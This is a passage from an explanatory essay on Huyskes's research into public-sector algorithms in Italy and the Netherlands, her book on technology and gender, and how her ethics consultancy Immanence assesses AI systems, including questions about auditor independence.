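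Officials may have had more ordinary reasons, such as being too busy, needing a superior's permission, or fearing they would say something a claimant could use in court. Some may have known too little to be useful, which would fit her findings about skills. Huyskes doesn't break down the reasons or give a comparable response rate for Dutch officials or for a less sensitive topic, so it is hard to say whether 14 out of 35 is low.

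Some officials may also have declined interviews because she led Privacy Network's advocacy during the fieldwork, while the association was sending information requests to central administrations. Her role probably affected who agreed, too. She started with three well-placed contacts from public bodies and found others through their referrals (snowball sampling). People found this way often share the outlook of those who recommend them, so the sample can't be representative, although she calls it that at one point.

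The paper also takes about half of its quotations from two interviewees, the employee of the Data Protection Authority and the employee of the state-controlled technology company. Both are well informed, but they often describe offices other than their own.

Huyskes is open about her advocacy role and presents it as an advantage because it gave her contacts, documents and knowledge of which bodies to approach. This is a fair point about access, but it doesn't address the worry that her role discouraged other people or biased the sample towards critics.

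She has a better reply on the refusals. She compared the interviews with documents and observation, so her conclusions don't rest on the refusals alone. She also cites the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who argues that closed meetings and reluctant interviewees are part of what a researcher of algorithms studies. Her other precedent is less helpful. Tiziano Bonini and her supervisor, Gandini, had similar trouble reaching the people who curate playlists for music streaming platforms. If private companies are just as hard for researchers to access, the refusals are weak evidence about Italian bureaucracy in particular.

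The refusals are therefore weak evidence of institutional black-boxing. The strongest remaining evidence is the court fight over Buona Scuola, in which the ministry withheld simple code until a judge intervened. The ministry's voluntary release of the later teacher algorithm in 2022 counts against this case because it shows that secrecy is not a fixed feature of the bureaucracy. It also supports Huyskes's view that disclosure is an institutional choice.

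### What the two countries have in common

In the comparative part of the thesis, Huyskes finds that officials in both countries increasingly defer responsibility to automated systems. This weakens accountability, because a citizen who wants to challenge a decision can't find anyone who admits to having made it. She builds on work by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who in 2002 described how discretion in large public agencies had moved from the officials who meet citizens to the people who design the computer systems.

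The similarity is notable because the technologies are so different. Dutch authorities used machine learning to look for fraud, while most of the Italian systems she studied apply simple formulas. If officials avoid responsibility in both countries, complex software can't be the only reason. The differences between the countries may come partly from the policy area rather than national culture, since the Dutch cases concern welfare and the main Italian one concerns school staffing. Comparing the same service in both countries would separate the effects of policy area and culture.

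### Her current research

Huyskes's postdoctoral project at PHILTECH is called "Towards a Decolonized Artificial Intelligence". Her link with Utrecht began during her doctorate, when she was a visiting researcher there. Utrecht's Data School has developed tools that help Dutch civil servants assess a data project's ethics and its effect on human rights. In their chapter, van Schie and colleagues say these tools take little account of the history of race, class and gender in a given policy area.

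The Milan project extends her interest in culture beyond Europe. Its researchers study how AI systems reproduce colonial inequalities through data collection, infrastructure, decision-making and technology transfer, according to PHILTECH's *Towards a Decolonized Artificial Intelligence*. They also study what happens when a system built around one society's values is used in another. They plan to combine analysis of technical features with case studies, and to propose other ways of designing AI.

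Huyskes organises the project's online seminars with Maria Sapignoli and Giuseppe Primiero. She announced the first series in March 2025, shortly before receiving her doctorate. The second, which probably dates from 2026, covers indigenous and other non-Western knowledge, feminist approaches and forms of computing that don't rely on statistics, according to the University of Milan's *Other Cultures of AI*. She does not appear to have published a research paper so far in 2026.

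## What does her book argue, and how does Immanence apply it?

Il Saggiatore published Huyskes's first book, *Tecnologia della rivoluzione* ("Technology of the Revolution"), in June 2024, a year before she finished her doctorate. It is written for general readers and uses the history of familiar objects to support her argument that technology is not neutral. The announcement of its Turin launch, Nexa's *OGR talks*, describes it as a genealogy of technologies, meaning a history that traces today's machines back to the choices and compromises behind them.

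As in her Leiden thesis, she treats a design as one choice among several that would have worked. The book looks at the people these choices left out, which is why she considers design political even when the designers see only a technical problem. She doesn't want to stop technological change. *Revolution technology, innovation and humanity*, a largely favourable review by Startupbusiness, says she considers it useless to try to stop progress, but not to try to steer it.

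### The bicycle, the microwave and Sara

Huyskes begins with a standard example from social constructivism, the bicycle, which its makers did not at first design for women. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s suited athletic young men who wanted to ride fast and show off, while a woman in a long skirt could hardly ride one. The lower "safety" bicycle suited many more people. The two machines reflected different ideas of what a bicycle was for, so technical progress alone doesn't explain why the high-wheeler came first.

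Many women took up the safety bicycle in the 1890s, and suffrage campaigners praised the freedom it gave them. The earlier machine, which had excluded women, gave way to it within about twenty years. This supports Huyskes's view that people can change a design. It also shows that the bicycle was not inherently discriminatory, and ignoring a group is different from designing against it.

The next example, the microwave oven, comes from the home. Huyskes had already taken Cynthia Cockburn and Susan Ormrod's study of it as a model for her doctoral research. According to AbeBooks' summary of *Gender and Technology in the Making*, the oven starts out as an advanced product of male engineering. Retailers then turn it into a family good, and it ends up in the kitchen beside other humble appliances associated with women. The oven illustrates the influence of gender on technology, one side of the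 relationship that Wajcman describes in *Feminist theories of technology* (2010), since firms developed and sold it in a society where men did most of the engineering and women most of the cooking.

The book's third example is Sara, an unemployed single mother and immigrant whom a mathematical model gives a high risk score because she resembles people the authorities accused before her, according to newitalianbooks' *Tecnologia della rivoluzione* (2024). Her profile is close to the one that Lighthouse Reports found among the highest-risk in Rotterdam. The publisher exaggerates in its summary when it says that these traits will make her a suspect for the rest of her life. Age was the most influential variable in the Rotterdam model, so Sara's score there would have changed as she got older. The danger to everyone with a similar profile, which Huyskes calls network determinism, is more serious.

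Huyskes draws on feminist work from the 1970s to the 2000s, much of which she thinks people have forgotten. *Gender and Technology*, a history of the field, traces its beginnings to the 1980s and to scholars including Sandra Harding, Donna Haraway and Cockburn. Early feminist studies of information technology covered office automation and computers in nursing, and the women in them were mostly employees whose work a computer changed. Huyskes asks similar questions about women who depend on what an office decides.

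She also gives a reason to worry more about software than about individual officials. As Startupbusiness explains it, one faulty program can harm a very large number of people, while one person's error rarely does unless that person is a head of state. Italy's 2016 teacher software is a good example. But a human rule can do the same, as the Dutch policy of reclaiming whole childcare allowances did. Centralisation also has an advantage, because one correction can fix a known fault in a program everywhere, while prejudice among hundreds of caseworkers is harder to find and remove.

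Her example from generative AI is weaker. In it, someone who asks for a picture of a person doing housework gets a woman in a kitchen, perhaps not a white one, although Startupbusiness reports that, according to the book's statistics, just as many men do these tasks. Counting everyone who does some housework hides how much each person does, and time-use surveys show that women in Italy do far more of it than men. The picture may therefore exaggerate a real imbalance rather than invent one. Huyskes wants people to notice that somebody still has to decide whether the software should repeat that imbalance.

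### Responsibility before a scandal

In her 2024 interview with Fondazione Bassetti, Huyskes said that responsibility lies with "those who hold control of these tools" and not with end users. She thinks the history of innovation has taught people that they stop being responsible for a task once they hand it to a machine. She also wants active interest groups of citizens that demand a part in decisions about technology.

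This principle clearly covers the agency that orders a fraud model and the company that builds it, and excuses the benefit recipient. It is less clear whether it excuses the caseworker, who is an end user of the software but has power over the recipient. Huyskes found in her doctoral research that officials increasingly defer to automated systems, so it would be odd to excuse caseworkers altogether.

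She also said that protest groups had recently formed in the United States and the Netherlands, but that Italy had not yet had a scandal to make people pay attention, and she asked whether it really needed one. This is surprising from someone who studied Buona Scuola, though she may have meant a scandal about discrimination, since the teachers complained mainly of errors and secrecy.

Her alternative is to consider a technology's effects during its design, when people can still change the dataset, the type of model, the indicators and their weights. She admits that it is hard to make people feel the urgency, and blames this partly on the belief that those with "nothing to hide" run no risk. She answers that once an organisation has built detailed profiles of people, anyone who later gains access with worse intentions will find them ready to use.

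Huyskes thinks designers often miss such problems because they judge a system by feasibility and statistical performance. She contrasts this technical efficiency with "social efficiency", which she doesn't define, but an invented example shows the difference. Suppose two fraud models each select 1,000 people for investigation and find 200 cases of fraud. The models are equally efficient for the city, but the second is worse for migrant mothers, who make up nearly all of the 800 people it wrongly selects. The 800 wrongly selected by the first come from every part of the population on benefits.

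Engineers can also measure this difference by comparing error rates between groups, so the line between technical and social efficiency is less sharp than she suggests. But no measurement can determine how many innocent people a city may investigate to find one fraud, which is why she wants other kinds of experts involved. She prefers interdisciplinary teams to computer scientists retrained to cover other fields, because she thinks people's training shapes the goals they pursue.

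In the book's concluding chapter, she compares innovation by a small, unrepresentative group to "living in someone else's dreams". An interdisciplinary team would only partly solve that problem, because a philosopher, a lawyer and an engineer can all come from the same small group.

### How Immanence works

Huyskes told Fondazione Bassetti that the companies designing technology were the most important audience for her message. She already had a company through which to reach them, Immanence, which she had founded in 2023 with Luna Bianchi. Bianchi, a lawyer who had managed intellectual property at a multinational for 11 years, led Privacy Network's lobbying on the EU AI Act, according to the speaker page for her talk *Native*. Immanence assesses the social effects and ethical risks of algorithms for businesses and public bodies. It is a *società benefit*, an Italian legal form for companies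 whose statutes commit them to a public benefit as well as profit.

The founders met after Huyskes gave a speech at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament. Innovation Origins dates the meeting to 26 February 2022, but that was a Saturday, when parliamentary committees do not normally hold hearings. Either the date is slightly wrong or she spoke at another kind of event there. Two of the Chamber's committees did hold hearings on the proposed AI Act before giving their opinion on it that April, but Camera dei deputati's *Documento finale* (2022), which contains the opinion, does not list the speakers, so the occasion remains uncertain.

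Bianchi described the company's method in an IO+ interview dated 25 April 2023. Immanence prefers to start when a client begins developing a system. Its staff first ask each of the client's departments about its priorities. Experts then examine the algorithm and consider whether it is the right kind for the job. Bianchi said people sometimes choose machine learning without much thought when they don't need it, and then have to work harder to control it. The staff also find out who developed and tested the algorithm, check the datasets for fairness, and set out possible problems, along with their consequences and solutions.

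Some clients want only a single ethics assessment, but Bianchi said most of the work was for clients who outsourced their AI ethics to Immanence for as long as they wanted. For these clients, the company reassesses the system whenever something changes, such as when users report a problem or when the client alters the algorithm or hires somebody new for a certain position. Bianchi accepted that this was technically consultancy but preferred the word "co-design", because she wanted clients to understand the ethical problems and not just receive solutions.

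The question about the type of model is a valuable part of this method. In Rotterdam, it could have led the city to ask whether it needed a predictive model at all. But a simpler system is not always safer, as the Buona Scuola software showed.

Bianchi says little about the people a system affects. The conversations take place within the client's organisation, and the "users" who report problems may be its own staff. Huyskes told Fondazione Bassetti that affected groups should take part in decisions, and in her Leiden thesis she wanted explanations to go to the person who received the decision. Immanence asks some of the same questions about a system's origins but gives the answers to the client.

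It is hard to judge how well the method works. Bianchi said in 2023 that she could not share much about specific issues because the projects were only starting, and the founders' later biographies mention no clients. Outsiders would need Immanence to publish at least one case showing what it found and what the client changed as a result.

Huyskes's current role at Immanence is also unclear. She was billed as chief executive and co-founder for the June 2023 talk *Digital Responsibility*, and Nexa called her co-chief executive a year later. Her PHILTECH profile in August 2026 listed her academic posts in Milan and Utrecht but not the company. Var Group's *Luna Bianchi*, a biography from 2025 or later, still describes Bianchi as co-chief executive, which implies that someone shares the job, but does not name that person.

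### Does harm come from design or from use?

Bianchi told Innovation Origins that Immanence wanted to change the idea that the outcomes of technology depend on how people use it. "Today they rather depend on how we create it," she said. This is too strong. The Chamber's committees traced the risks of AI to design, data and what end users do with it, and Huyskes's own thesis includes the use of a score among the places where bias can enter. The same model would do very different amounts of harm depending on whether a city responded to a high score with an offer of help or a fraud investigation.

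The best reply is that design limits how people can use a system. A caseworker who receives a score without reasons can't easily question it, however careful she is. The Camera dei deputati committees partly agreed, noting that design choices can cause errors even when the data meet the required standard. In public services, it is also usually an institution, not the person affected, that decides what happens after a high score. Those in control are then still responsible for harmful use, as Huyskes says, but they include officials and legislators as well as designers.

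Immanence's method is more balanced than Bianchi's slogan. She also said that clients need constant monitoring instead of fixed formulas because AI relies heavily on context and human input. She calls later intervention "ethical maintenance" and considers it second best to prevention. But maintenance may be the first real opportunity to address harms that appear only when officials start using a system.

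### Can a paid adviser be independent?

Several scholars distrust AI ethics in general, although none of the criticism below is about Immanence. Tafani (2023), in *L'etica come specchietto per le allodole* ("Ethics as a Decoy"), argues that large technology companies funded "AI ethics" as a story to make self-regulation seem plausible and protect their products from the law. This charge doesn't fit Huyskes and Bianchi well, since both campaigned for binding rules.

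A second criticism concerns ethics-washing, which *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes as the use of ethics to improve a company's reputation without limiting what it does. Even if the adviser is sincere, a client could advertise the hire and ignore the advice.

A further problem is that clients pay for their own audits. *AI auditing* (2024) looks at three consultancies, ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, and concludes that their audits are subordinate to what clients need. The best evidence that payment matters is a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, cited in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). The auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors to firms at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment may explain only part of the improvement.

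Immanence's clients pay it directly, and it offers both assessments and ongoing design help. If it assessed a system it had helped design, it would be judging its own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors keep assurance strictly separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their income. These recommendations are for auditors of the largest AI developers, but avoiding dependence on one client would be difficult for any firm as small as Immanence was in 2023, when it had two employees.

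In 2023 both founders campaigned through policy roles at Privacy Network while their company was preparing clients for the AI Act. Stricter rules would probably have increased demand for the company's services. The founders were open about both roles, and there is no evidence that the business influenced Privacy Network's positions.

There is still a good case for close cooperation. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, argue that ethics auditing works best as a continuous, constructive process that covers the whole system. An adviser who joins early can change the data or the model before anyone is harmed, while an outside auditor often arrives when those choices are expensive to reverse. This argument closely fits Immanence's approach and is a strong defence of its advisory work. But the company still isn't a suitable judge of the finished product,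 so a client that wanted to reassure the public would need a different auditor.

Public bodies could also publish Immanence's assessments, as the Observatory asks ministries to do with their own. Citizens could then see which recommendations the administration had followed.
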